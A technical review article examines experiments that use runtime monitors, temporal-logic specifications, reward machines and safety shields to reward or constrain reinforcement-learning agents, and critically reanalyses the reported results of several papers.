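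Each reward has its own scale, so the agents' total rewards can't be compared. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore wrote a "task completion" measure for each environment, which gives a score between 0 and 1 at the last step of an episode. The agent never receives this score. The percentages below are averages over all training episodes, including the early ones when the agent acts almost at random, so a high percentage can reflect fast learning as well as a good final policy.

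| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | **99.07** | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Cartpole | **44.67** | 30.92 | 33.34 |
| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | **42.28** |
| Pendulum | **74.39** | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | **62.16** | 58.96 |
| Cliff Walking | **85.33** | 84.38 | 84.95 |
| Taxi | **71.19** | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Bipedal Walker | **16.78** | 7.43 | 14.43 |
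| Lunar Lander | **57.45** | 43.44 | 45.61 |
| Island Navigation | **96.81** | 76.37 | 76.72 |
| Conveyor Belt | **60.96** | 27.1 | 28.70 |
| Sokoban | 50.23 | 52.00 | **53.15** |

The hand-written reward scored highest in nine environments, the graded monitor in two and the Boolean monitor in one. The graded monitor scored higher than the Boolean monitor in eleven environments.

The paper describes these results more favourably. It says that the graded monitor "consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean monitor", but in Frozen Lake the graded monitor scored 3.2 points lower. It also says that the graded monitor "sometimes surpasses" the hand-written reward, which it did in three environments, by 0.1, 2.5 and 2.9 points. Where the hand-written reward did better, its lead was often much larger, including 32 points in Conveyor Belt and 20 in Island Navigation.

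### Why the hand-written rewards scored higher

One reason is that the monitors had less information. Adalat and Belardinelli built their labels only from what the agent can observe, while a hand-written reward can use anything in the simulator. In Bipedal Walker, for example, the agent can't observe how far the robot has travelled, so the monitor rewards an upright posture and a steady forward speed instead of distance. A labelling function with access to the simulator would remove this disadvantage.

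The completion measure, however, tends to favour the monitors, because the same people wrote both, often from the same labels. In Bipedal Walker, it averages the two facts that the monitor rewards, though the hand-written reward still scored higher. In Cartpole, it averages the monitor's "balanced" and "reach_goal" values. For Cartpole, the researchers also added a bonus for being near the goal position to the environment's usual reward of +1 per step. This made the comparison fairer, but it means that they designed all three rewards as well as the completion measure.

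The specifications themselves explain some of the low scores. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Both monitors use these properties and weights:

- □¬in_water, weight 100
- ◇at_goal, weight 50
- a time penalty of −1 per step

A dry agent receives 100 − 1 = 99 at every step before it reaches the goal, and 100 + 50 − 1 = 149 when it gets there. If the episode then ends, the best policy is never to reach the goal, because staying dry indefinitely is worth 99 / (1 − 0.9) = 990 with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9. The completion measure gives partial credit for being near the goal, so the monitors' scores of about 76% would fit agents that stay safe a few cells away.

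Taxi has a similar problem. Once the agent has been to the passenger's location, ◇at_passenger gives a reward of 30 at every later step, or 29 after the time penalty. Driving around indefinitely therefore has a discounted return of 290, while delivering the passenger gives a single reward of 129 and ends the episode. Picking up the passenger counts for half of the completion score and delivery for the other half, and agents trained with the monitors scored 46.5% and 52.8%.

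These are the rewards for progress that the theory identifies as a risk, and different weights could remove the incentive. Results from these two environments therefore do not show that monitor rewards are unsuitable for training agents on such tasks.

Conveyor Belt is hard for another reason. The agent has only four or five steps to rescue a vase from a moving belt before it falls and breaks, but the episode then continues, for up to 100 steps in all. Under the safety rule described earlier, the monitor gives the same fixed reward at every step after the vase breaks, whatever the agent does. Early in training, most of the agent's experience may come from these steps.

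### How much grading helped

The graded monitor's lead over the Boolean one averages 11.7 points, but Acrobot and Pendulum account for more than four-fifths of the total. In the other ten environments the average lead is 2.4 points.

The Acrobot result is hard to interpret. The agent has to swing a two-part arm up to a target height. The Boolean monitor gives a reward of 10 for reaching the target and −1 per step. Gymnasium's standard reward is almost the same, at −1 per step until the arm reaches the target. Both should teach the agent to finish as fast as possible, yet one scored 99% and the other 5%. One possible explanation is that the printed specification differs from the code. The graded monitor also had advantages unrelated to grading, because it weighted the goal at 50 instead of 10 and added a reward for upward speed.

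In Taxi, both monitors use yes-or-no facts, so the graded monitor's lead of six points can't come from grading. The formulas differ. To penalise dropping off a passenger who isn't in the taxi, the Boolean monitor attaches −50 to

□(act_drop_off ∧ ¬has_passenger)

The □ formula holds only if every step so far has been an illegal drop-off, so a single ordinary move removes the penalty for the rest of the episode. The graded monitor uses ◇□ instead, which depends on the latest step, so the agent receives the penalty for each illegal drop-off when it happens.

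Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shows roughly how much scores can differ without grading. The paper lists the same formulas, weights and yes-or-no facts for both monitors. (One weight has the wrong sign as printed, so the agent is penalized 10 for every step it stays out of the holes.) On yes-or-no facts, the graded monitor's minima and maxima give the same results as the Boolean monitor's "and" and "or", so the two should produce identical rewards. Their scores still differ by 3.2 points. Six of the graded monitor's eleven leads over the Boolean one are smaller than that, as are both of its wins over every other reward.

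The win in Mountain Car has a further weakness. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and reach a flag. The completion measure is the car's horizontal position, scaled from 0 at the left edge (−1.2) to 1 at the flag (0.5). The bottom of the valley is at about −0.52, so a car that never leaves it scores

(−0.52 + 1.2) / (0.5 + 1.2) = 0.40

The three rewards scored 39.8%, 37.0% and 42.3%. If the graded monitor's agent had reached the flag in 4% of episodes and ended all the others at the bottom, its average would be about the same. This environment is a poor test of the differences between the rewards, because all the agents seem to have spent most of their training without having learned the task.

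The published margins of error make these small differences look more certain than they are. For Mountain Car, the margin is ±0.07 points from ten training runs. If it reflected variation between runs, the ten averages would have to agree to within about a tenth of a point, which would be unusual for neural networks trained from different random seeds. The margin was probably calculated by treating every episode as a separate sample. Episodes from one run depend on the same learned policy, so this method understates how much the results could differ in another ten runs.

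The paper also claims that graded monitors reduce the time to convergence, the point at which an agent's average reward stops changing much. Agents trained with the graded monitor converged earlier than those trained with the Boolean one in three grid tasks and later in three. In the six physics tasks, they never met the criterion for convergence. Some of the reported times also conflict with the paper's definition, which requires a stable average over five intervals of 32 episodes. No run can meet this before episode 160, but the average reported for the graded monitor in Cliff Walking is 2.3 episodes. Time to convergence is also a poor measure of success, because an agent can settle quickly on a bad policy, as agents trained with each monitor did in Island Navigation.

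### What a comparison of rewards can show

Ordinary code with the same memory can produce the same rewards as a monitor. Any difference in performance beyond chance must therefore come from what the designer chose to reward, what the agent can observe, or the learning algorithm, which may use the monitor's structure. An experiment that changes several of these at once can show that one design trains a better agent than another in a given environment, but it can't rank monitors and reward functions in general.

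Researchers could run more controlled tests. To measure the effect of grading, they can keep the formula, weights and observations fixed and change only whether the facts are graded, much as Bozkurt and colleagues did when they ran their STL reward machine with yes-or-no transitions. They can also tune the learning algorithm separately for each reward. Adalat and Belardinelli used the same default settings for all three rewards, but a learning rate that suits rewards of −1 may not suit rewards of 50. Someone who designed none of the rewards could define the measure of success.

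Much of the case for monitors is that they should save the people who write rewards work and help them avoid mistakes, but none of these experiments measured working time or counted errors. A direct test would be to give programmers the same requirements in English, ask some to write formulas and others to write ordinary reward code, and compare how long they took and how many faults each version contained. The misprinted or mistaken formulas in *MoVEMo* and the Taxi specification suggest that formal notation alone doesn't prevent errors.

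Average scores also give little information about which parts of a specification affected the agent. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) observes that researchers have mainly tested whether logic-based rewards improve results such as return or learning speed, and have paid less attention to which clauses mattered to the learned policy. In the Boolean monitor for Taxi, for example, the penalty for illegal drop-offs stops applying after the first ordinary move, so deleting that clause would change almost nothing. The monitor's completion score of 46.5% does not show this.

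## Experiments on monitors with memory and on what the agent sees of them

In the simulated tasks described so far, a few bits of memory or one running minimum were enough to work out the reward. Counting tasks need more memory. Suppose a run must consist of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, and a designer builds a monitor with 100 states to check this. There are 101 possible openings with 0 to 100 As, so at least two of them, say 40 As and 70 As, leave the monitor in the same state. If 40 Bs follow, the monitor gives the same verdict in both cases, although only the first run is correct. Adding states only moves the problem to longer runs, because every count needs its own state.

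### Variables and parameters in the Runtime Monitoring Language

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), in which designers write RMLGym's properties, avoids this limit by storing values. In *RML*, Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues define the language's meaning by translating it into a calculus of traces. The first part of a specification lists event types, which serve as a labelling function. For example, `move(x, y)` matches any event that records a move in direction x over distance y. The second part, called the term, gives the order in which events may occur, using sequence, choice, repetition and a few other operators.

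Variables let a monitor store a value from one event and use it at a later one. In an example by Donnelly and colleagues, a robot that moves north by some distance y must next move south by the same distance. If the robot moves north by 3, the monitor stores the 3 and then accepts only a southward move of 3. An ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for every distance.

Parameters add arithmetic. The developers' guide, *Runtime Monitoring Language*, uses one to track the size of a queue, adding 1 when an item enters and subtracting 1 when an item leaves. Donnelly and colleagues use the same device to check for equal numbers of As and Bs:

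```
Main = A<1>
A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ B<n-1>)
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n-1> else b
```

The second line means "read an A, then either continue with `A<n+1>` or switch to `B<n-1>`". The monitor's state is whatever remains of the formula, and the monitor rewrites it after each event. On the trace AABB it goes through these steps:

| Event read | What may still follow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | `A<1>` | temporarily false |
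| A | `A<2> ∨ B<0>` | temporarily false |
| A | `A<3> ∨ B<1>` | temporarily false |
| B | `B<0>` | temporarily false |
| B | nothing | temporarily true |

After the first A, the run could continue with another A or finish with a single B, written `B<0>`. The second A rules out the single B and leaves two Bs, written `B<1>`. The first B rules out any more As, and the second B completes the pattern. The final verdict is only temporarily true because any further event would break the pattern.

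The formula is three lines long, but it can turn into infinitely many different remainders, one for each number of As.

### Sending the monitor state to the agent

The RML reward machine, Donnelly and colleagues' successor to RMLGym, gives the agent the monitor state, which here is the remaining formula. The monitor states in the product process are therefore all the possible remaining formulas.

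The remaining formula can also trigger rewards. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, the agent received 100 for "temporarily true", 0 for "temporarily false" and −40 for "permanently false". It received another 10 whenever the monitor state changed, and 2 the first time it met each combination of monitor state and environment state. They describe the reward of 10 as automated reward shaping, but it doesn't have the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. With the counting formula, an agent that could keep reading As would earn 10 for each one without ever starting on the Bs.

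An infinite set of monitor states also removes the usual convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning, because the agent cannot try every action in every state repeatedly, as the guarantee requires. Donnelly and colleagues discuss two partial remedies. One gives each stored value its own slot in a vector of fixed length, but this can lose information the task requires. The other passes the number itself to a neural network, which may learn to treat a count of 41 much like a count of 40, but convergence is still not guaranteed.

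A time limit makes the set finite again, since an agent that acts 200 times can't read more than 200 As. The table may still be very large. Donnelly and colleagues experimented only on tasks with finitely many monitor states.

### The numeric letter task

Their main comparison was with counting reward automata, which Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) created in *Counting Reward Automata* by adding counters to a reward machine. Each transition can increase or decrease a counter by a whole number, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. With two counters, such a machine can carry out any computation.

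Bester and colleagues tested counting automata in LetterEnv, a grid with letters on some of its squares. A turns into B after the agent has visited it N times, and the agent then has to visit B, C and finally D, N times. One counting automaton handled every N, whereas each value of N needed its own ordinary reward machine.

In Donnelly and colleagues' version, the agent visits A only once and A shows a number N from 1 to 10. The agent must then visit B, C and D in that order, with N visits to D. Visiting a letter out of order ends the attempt. The researchers ran each method 20 times for each N.

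For N up to 3, agents with the RML monitor learned faster than agents that combined a counting automaton with plain Q-learning, but more slowly than agents that combined one with counterfactual Q-learning. Counterfactual Q-learning extends the Q-learning method described earlier for reward machines to counter values. For N above 3, both kinds of agent with counting automata failed.

They failed because the researchers had defined their automata only for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, so the value 4 was not an event the machine could read. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was arbitrary, and seven more transitions would have covered the whole experiment. The result shows that RML is convenient, because its event type `a_match(n)` accepts any number. It does not show a limit on what counters can do or what agents can learn with them.

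The differences in speed are also hard to interpret. Success earned ten times the reward of an intermediate step under the RML rewards, while the counting automata gave a reward of 1 for every transition that advanced the task. The paper mentions an exploration bonus for the RML and counterfactual agents, but not for plain Q-learning.

Donnelly and colleagues also compare how much a designer has to write when the next step depends on a count. After N As and a B, the agent must go to C if N is below a fixed number M, and to D otherwise. RML needs one "if" for this, while the paper argues that a counting automaton needs M branches because it can only test whether a counter is zero.

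However, the automaton could count down. Bester and colleagues' definition allows a transition to add any whole number, so the automaton can set a counter to M at the start and subtract 1 for each A until the counter reaches zero. If the counter is zero when B arrives, N was at least M. This takes one counter and the same few states for every M.

### When the agent can't see the monitor state

A second experiment tested whether the agent needs to observe the monitor state. Donnelly and colleagues fixed N at 1, so the agent had to visit A, B, C and D once each, and trained three kinds of agent for 1,000 episodes:

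| Agent | Sees the monitor state? | Extra reward when the state changes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RML reward machine | yes | yes | learned the task |
| RML reward machine, ablated | yes | no | learned the task, and reached constant success slightly earlier |
| RMLGym | no | no | did not learn the task reliably |

A square next to C shows how much trouble the hidden history can cause. If the agent has already visited A and B, moving to C is the right step. If it hasn't, the same move fails and earns −40. Suppose that early in training only one visit in ten to that square comes after A and B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct move is worth at most 90, because the reward of 100 is at least one step further on. An agent that doesn't see the monitor state has a single estimate for both situations, which averages at most

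0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−40) = −27

so it learns to avoid C. An agent that sees the monitor state keeps a separate estimate for each situation.

This makes the task hard to learn but not necessarily impossible. An agent without memory could still follow a route through the four letters if that route never requires two different moves from the same observation.

Besides visibility, the experiment also changed the learning rate and the share of actions chosen at random. The agents that saw the monitor state had a learning rate of 0.5 and started with 40% random actions, a share that shrank by 1% at a time. RMLGym's agents had a learning rate of 0.01 and started with 75%, shrinking by 0.1% at a time. If the share shrank once per episode, RMLGym's agents were still choosing about 28% of their actions at random at the end, while the others had almost stopped. The researchers counted successes during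 training, so these random actions would have caused many of the counted attempts to fail.

Donnelly and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best for RMLGym, so it is less likely that poor settings put the method at a disadvantage. Random moves can even help an agent that cannot see its history, because always making the same move in a given square may send it round in circles. Still, training the same agent with and without the monitor state, using the same search over settings each time, would have been a cleaner test.

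The ablation suggests that intermediate rewards mattered much less than the monitor's visibility to the agent. The rewards generally sped up early learning, but both versions settled at about the same time. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the ablated version's small lead to chance errors from random actions. With only four letters to visit, an agent can find the final reward by luck, so the test doesn't show how useful intermediate rewards would be in longer tasks.

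### How much of the monitor state the agent needs

In the numeric letter task, the monitor has to count the visits to D, but the agent doesn't. The episode ends after the last required visit, so the agent can keep returning to D until then. Its best move is the same whether three visits remain or seven. A tabular learner that observes the count still has to learn the best move separately for each count, unless it uses counterfactual updates.

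Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, study when an agent can do without part of the monitor's memory. Their machines store symbols in a stack, adding and removing them only at the top. In one task the agent explores a maze to find treasure and must then retrace its path to the exit. The machine puts each move on the stack as the agent explores, so on the way back the top symbol shows which move to reverse next.

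With four directions and a path of up to ten moves, the stack can have 1,398,101 different contents. An agent that sees only the top symbol has just five cases, the four directions and an empty stack, and can still choose every move correctly.

To find out whether the top k symbols are enough in another task, Varricchione and colleagues first solve the task with a stack of limited height that is fully visible. They then check that situations differing only below the top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. Requiring the same value is stricter than necessary. If the maze gives a discounted reward at the exit, a longer way back has a lower value even when the next move is the same, so the maze would fail the check. The check also requires solving the larger problem first, which limits how much work it can save.

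### Learning the memory from experience

An agent can also try to learn what it needs to remember. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests this in a simple setting. The agent sees a sequence of symbols and chooses some of them, while the environment chooses the rest at random. The agent never sees the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the final state is accepting. In one version the sequence must contain an even number of 1s, so an agent that controls the last symbol has to know whether the count so far is odd. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes how to learn the automaton from raw observations such as images.

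The actor-predictor method of Brozovich and colleagues trains two neural networks in turn and doesn't build an automaton. The predictor reads the whole history of the run and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification at a later step. The actor chooses actions based on the current environment state and the numbers in the predictor's second-to-last layer, which take the place of the monitor state.

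The idea is that progress through a task affects the chance of finishing it, so a network that predicts success well has to represent that progress. The proof that this is enough assumes that, in any given environment state, the chances of success for different automaton states differ by more than 4ε, where the predictor's error is at most ε.

With an error of one percentage point, this condition requires the chances of success to be more than four points apart, so the proof can cover at most 25 automaton states. The condition also excludes tasks in which two histories call for different actions but are equally likely to lead to success. For example, a red light might mean "go left" and a green light "go right", with both doors equally easy to reach. The predictor's internal numbers may still differ between the two histories, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

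In the main counting experiment, the agent moved on a 10 × 10 grid and had to complete an errand "a" some number of times, then an errand "b" the same number of times. Each errand meant visiting a landmark and going on to a common end point. Unlike in the letter tasks, the agent itself chose the number n, so it had to remember how many errands it had completed. Its reward was n. The table gives the average reward over five training runs:

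| Method | Given an automaton? | Extra weight on high rewards? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-predictor | no | yes | 7.37 |
| Actor-predictor | no | no | 1.0 |
| CyclER | yes, for n up to 15 | no | 2.0 |
| GRPO | no | no | 1.0 |
| PPO | no | no | 0.98 |

CyclER is an earlier method that rewards progress through an automaton. GRPO trains a policy by comparing each run's reward with the rewards of other runs in its group. The GRPO and PPO agents and the predictor all used Mamba, a type of network with its own memory.

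Four of the five actor-predictor runs reached n = 9, and the fifth settled on one errand of each kind. Each pair of errands takes 36 moves, so the most an agent could reach in a 400-step episode was n = 11.

The limit on counting in CyclER's finite automaton does not explain its agents' low score, because the automaton covered n = 9 and the agents stopped at n = 2. Brozovich and colleagues present the automaton's 137 states as a sign of how badly finite automata scale.

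The extra weight on high rewards explains more of the improvement. Before comparing runs, the actor-predictor method replaces each reward R with exp(βR). With β = 10, a run that reaches n = 3 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that reaches n = 2. With β = 1, which the researchers treat as unweighted, the agents did no better than GRPO's. The paper does not report GRPO with the stronger weighting, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the predictor. The predictor had some effect, because replacing its Mamba network with either of two other kinds reduced the average reward to about 0.2.

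Such strong weighting also encourages risk-taking, because a small chance of completing one more pair of errands can outweigh the near-certain loss of everything. This makes it poorly suited to a safety requirement.

In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting certain landmarks while avoiding another landmark and a second robot. The actor-predictor method achieved an average reward of 0.0905. CyclER reached 0.0724, and LCER, the method of Voloshin and colleagues that uses eventual discounting, reached 0.0566. CyclER and LCER both had access to the automaton. The actor-predictor method was the slowest to converge because it received no rewards for progress and had to learn the memory as well as the task.

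Brozovich and colleagues then checked whether the predictor had learned the automaton's state. A linear classifier recovered the state from the predictor's internal numbers with more than 99% accuracy for two robot specifications and 94% for the counting task, where the standard deviation between runs was about 10 points. High accuracy shows that the information was available to the actor, but not that the actor used it.

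The method still needs a program that checks completed runs, because this check provides both the rewards and the predictor's training labels. The designer therefore still has to write a correct specification, but loses the readable monitor state that could help explain why an agent acted as it did.

### Monitors that observe different facts

So far the agent has observed the same world as the monitor and lacked only the monitor's memory. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) considers monitors with their own sensors, called restraining bolts after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. The bolt adds rewards to the agent's usual ones and gives the agent the state of the bolt's automaton, but not the facts that led to that state.

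In one of their examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the items and people are, but can't recognise individuals or remember who has received what. The bolt can observe each person's identity, age and items received. It rewards the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to do this after about a minute of training.

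The arrangement lets a designer use the same bolt with different agents. In the video game Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, while another could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to follow the rule but developed different policies for doing so.

The researchers chose the training times so that each agent would always find a policy that met its specification. The experiments therefore show that the approach can work, but not how often it would fail. The researchers also did not test agents without access to the automaton state.

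According to the paper's main theorem, the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton state alone. The proof requires that the facts hidden from the agent but visible to the bolt don't help predict what happens next once the agent's observations, the automaton state and the action are known. The paper does not state this as an assumption, and it is often false. In Breakout, for example, the agent observes the ball and the paddle but not the bricks, and the ball's next bounce depends on which bricks remain.

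The party robot could succeed because the guests always sat in the same places. It could learn by trial and error which seat should not get alcohol, without knowing anyone's age. If the guests changed seats between episodes, the robot could not tell where the minor was sitting before serving a drink, and the automaton state would reveal the mistake only afterwards. De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the bolt's specification, even after training.

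### Monitors on a different clock

A restraining bolt reads the world at every step the agent takes. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, adds a clock, a second finite machine that selects the steps at which the monitor reads the world. At other steps, the monitor's state stays the same and its reward is 0.

Suppose the clock ticks whenever q is true, and the property is ○p, "p holds at the next step". On the monitor's clock, this means that p must hold the second time q is true. Without a clock, the designer would have to write

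¬q U (q ∧ ○(¬q U (p ∧ q)))

A program can combine the clock and the monitor into one machine. If the clock has k states and the monitor has m, the combined machine has at most k × m states. The paper proves that this machine gives the correct rewards, but includes no experiments with trained agents.

The agent has to observe the clock's state as well as the monitor's. If the clock ticks every other step, the agent gets the reward for reaching the goal at one step but not a step later.

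## Experiments on monitors that block an action and penalise it

A restraining bolt can penalise the party robot only after it has served the wrong drink, but a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can prevent the mistake. This is called shielding, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to do it. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent lets it propose any action and replaces the unsafe ones. The designer can also penalise the agent for each blocked action, so that it learns from unsafe choices even though they were never carried out.

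### WiseML

*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2019) presents WiseML, a tool that combines blocking and penalties. The designer writes one monitor for each rule, or invariant. A "meta-monitor" switches on each monitor only when its rule is relevant, so the monitor for "don't step forward onto water" runs only when the agent is next to water.

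In one test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal behind a wall with a door. Water covers a quarter of the free cells, and stepping on it kills the agent. The agent can't see hazards in the next room until it turns on a light. The rules are to avoid water, keep the light on, light a room before entering it, press the switch when the light is off, and open a closed door.

The last two rules have the form "whenever A happens, B eventually follows". A monitor could never block an action under such a rule, because B might still happen later. The researchers therefore required B at the next step.

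The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for dying and −0.005 for each step. With WiseML, it also received −0.1 for each attempted violation. The researchers generated 30 grids of each size and trained ten agents with WiseML and ten without it on every grid, for 3,000 runs in total.

| Grid | Runs that converged, with WiseML | Runs that converged, without | How much faster with WiseML | Deaths per converged run, without WiseML |
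|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 46% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 39% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 42% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 41% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 55% | 3,053 |

No agent died with WiseML, as expected from correct blocking when the simulator gave the monitors the exact location of the water. The speed figures are less certain because speeds could be compared only on grids where some agents converged without WiseML. On the largest grids, only 6 of 300 runs without WiseML converged.

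WiseML also did part of the task. If the agent faced a closed door and proposed something other than opening it, the monitor opened the door, and it turned on the light in the same way. Mallozzi and colleagues describe their rules as unrelated to the agent's task, but they also call turning on the light an implicit sub-goal. The faster learning could come from this help, from the penalties or from the agent surviving long enough to find the goal. WiseML can penalise without blocking, which could have separated these effects, but every monitor in the experiment also blocked.

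The researchers used WiseML only during training and did not test the agents without it afterwards. An agent that still proposed stepping onto water on 1% of its steps would lose an average of only 0.001 reward per step in training, but without the monitor it would soon drown.

### Monitors from a proved physical model

On a grid, it is easy to tell that a forward step leads into water. A car needs time to slow down, so its monitor has to predict whether an action that looks harmless now will make a crash unavoidable. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), derive such monitors from a mathematical proof. They modelled a car following another car and used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove that the two never collide if the follower obeys certain rules. Another program, ModelPlex, then turned the model into two monitors:

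- The controller monitor checks whether the rules allow a proposed action.
- The model monitor checks whether the latest observed movement agrees with the model's equations.

Suppose the follower can change the relative speed of the two cars by 2 m/s every second, in either direction, and chooses an action once a second. It is closing in at 4 m/s and proposes to speed up. A second later it would be closing in at 6 m/s and the gap would have shrunk by 5 metres. Cancelling a closing speed of 6 m/s takes another 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 metres. The controller monitor therefore allows the action only if the gap is at least 14 metres.

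As long as the observations fit the model, the agent can choose only among allowed actions. When they don't, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try any action. After 100,000 training steps, the researchers ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states, and the table shows the results. In the version with jolts, each step had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together.

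| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Jolts, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Jolts, ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors nearly eliminated crashes, but the agents that used them lost the car in front from 96% of starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer of these losses than ordinary Q-learning, but their table shows more than five times as many. Ordinary Q-learning was a weak comparison, since it crashed almost as often after 100,000 steps as after 1,000. Fulton and Platzer don't say whether the monitors still limited the agents' actions during these tests.

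In a final experiment, the model monitor also supplied a reward. When the observations stopped fitting the model, the agent received more reward for getting closer to behaviour that the model could explain. With a 50% chance of a jolt at each step, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34, and with a 5% chance it fell from 3 to 2. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The reward is only indirectly related to safety, because a car can crash while behaving exactly as the model predicts.

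In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out another limitation: someone has to define the model's variables, such as positions and speeds, by hand. They note that researchers later trained a detector to find the positions of dangerous objects in images. The monitor then depends on the detector as well as the model.

### Turning the proof into a graded reward

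Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used the same kind of monitor to reward an agent without blocking any actions. They applied a proved model of a train protection system to a simulated car on a road with changing speed limits. The monitor checks whether the car can still slow down in time for the next limit. If the car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a 40 km/h limit and can brake at no more than 3 m/s², full braking is the only action that satisfies the monitor from about 66 metres before the sign.

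They scored the monitor's formula using minima and maxima, much as in signal temporal logic, but used the score only to penalise violations. Rewarding a wide safety margin could have taught the agent to drive too slowly. The monitor's penalty replaced the speeding penalty in a hand-written reward that also covered slow driving, energy use and jerky movement.

Agents trained with the monitor's penalty converged after about 1,250 rounds of training, compared with 3,000 for those trained with the hand-written reward. The learning rates differed by a factor of ten, however, so the penalty may not be the cause of the faster convergence. Some of the agents trained with the penalty still broke the speed limit where the next limit was lower than the current one. Qian and Mitsch don't report how many. They suggest adding a shield.

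They also deliberately altered the monitor's input, giving it the current speed limit instead of the next one. The monitor therefore checked that the car could slow to 80 km/h by the sign where the limit dropped to 40 km/h. One agent trained this way, with extra weight on speed, aimed for 80 km/h at the sign and entered the slower zone too fast. The proof was still valid, but it covered slowing to 80 km/h when the car needed to slow to 40 km/h.

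Even with the intended inputs, the printed formula doesn't penalise a car for exceeding the current limit if the car isn't accelerating and still has room to slow down for the next limit.

### What the agent learns from a block

Suppose an agent on the cliff grid is directly above the cliff and proposes to step down. The monitor blocks the move and sends the agent right instead. Without a penalty, Q-learning credits "down" with the outcome of moving right. The two actions end up with equal value estimates, so if the designer later removes the monitor, an agent that breaks ties randomly will step off the cliff half the time.

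A shield that offers only safe actions can leave the agent worse prepared to act without it. Because the shield never offers the unsafe move "down", the agent's estimate for that move keeps its starting value, often 0. Each step on the grid gives a reward of -1, so the estimates for most other moves become negative, and "down" looks best once the shield is removed.

A penalty tells the agent that the blocked action was bad. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, make it larger for larger corrections:

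reward − α × (proposed action − executed action)²

If the monitor cuts a proposed speed of 3 to 2, the agent's penalty is α, and if it cuts 5 to 2, the penalty is 9α. In principle, the best policy never proposes anything the monitor would correct, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the outcome in practice depends on α and that training may not remove every unsafe proposal.

The penalty also makes the reward depend on which actions the monitor flags. A false alarm stops the agent from taking a harmless action once, and the penalty also teaches the agent to avoid that action. If the monitor misses a dangerous action, the action is neither blocked nor penalised.

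Some false alarms are unavoidable even when the model is exactly right. van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, give the example of a car whose sensor can't distinguish an icy road from having left the road. After the readings "dry, icy, icy", the chance that the car is off the road is 13/22, or 59%, so a monitor with a 25% threshold should raise an alarm. But if every alarm carried a penalty, the agent would be penalised while still on the road in 41% of these cases. van der Maas and Junges also prove that checking whether a monitor raises exactly the right alarms is computationally hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the model.

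### Removing the monitor after training

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Simulated robots cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. During training, a central safety filter corrects every unsafe action. The researchers wanted to remove the filter after training because it needs information from every robot. For 20 robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available.

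Teams of three robots were trained in several ways and tested without the filter. Each row below covers 300 test episodes with four obstacles.

| Training with the filter | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for corrections | 98.3% | 100% |
| Penalty for corrections, plus a safety reward | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Learning only from the corrected actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
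| Learning from the corrected actions and copying the filter near collisions | 0% | 93.4% |

Robots trained without a penalty depended almost completely on the filter. Training with the penalty reduced collisions, but most of the penalised robots never reached their goals, even with the filter on. Their safety reward discouraged them from approaching any obstacle, and every route through the crowded arena passed close to one. With two obstacles, nearly all of the penalised robots reached their goals, but 22.7% of episodes included a collision.

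This second method adapts one that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) developed for single robots in *CBF-RL*. They trained a humanoid robot that later climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the method also worked much better for a robot on its own, which collided in at most 4% of episodes.

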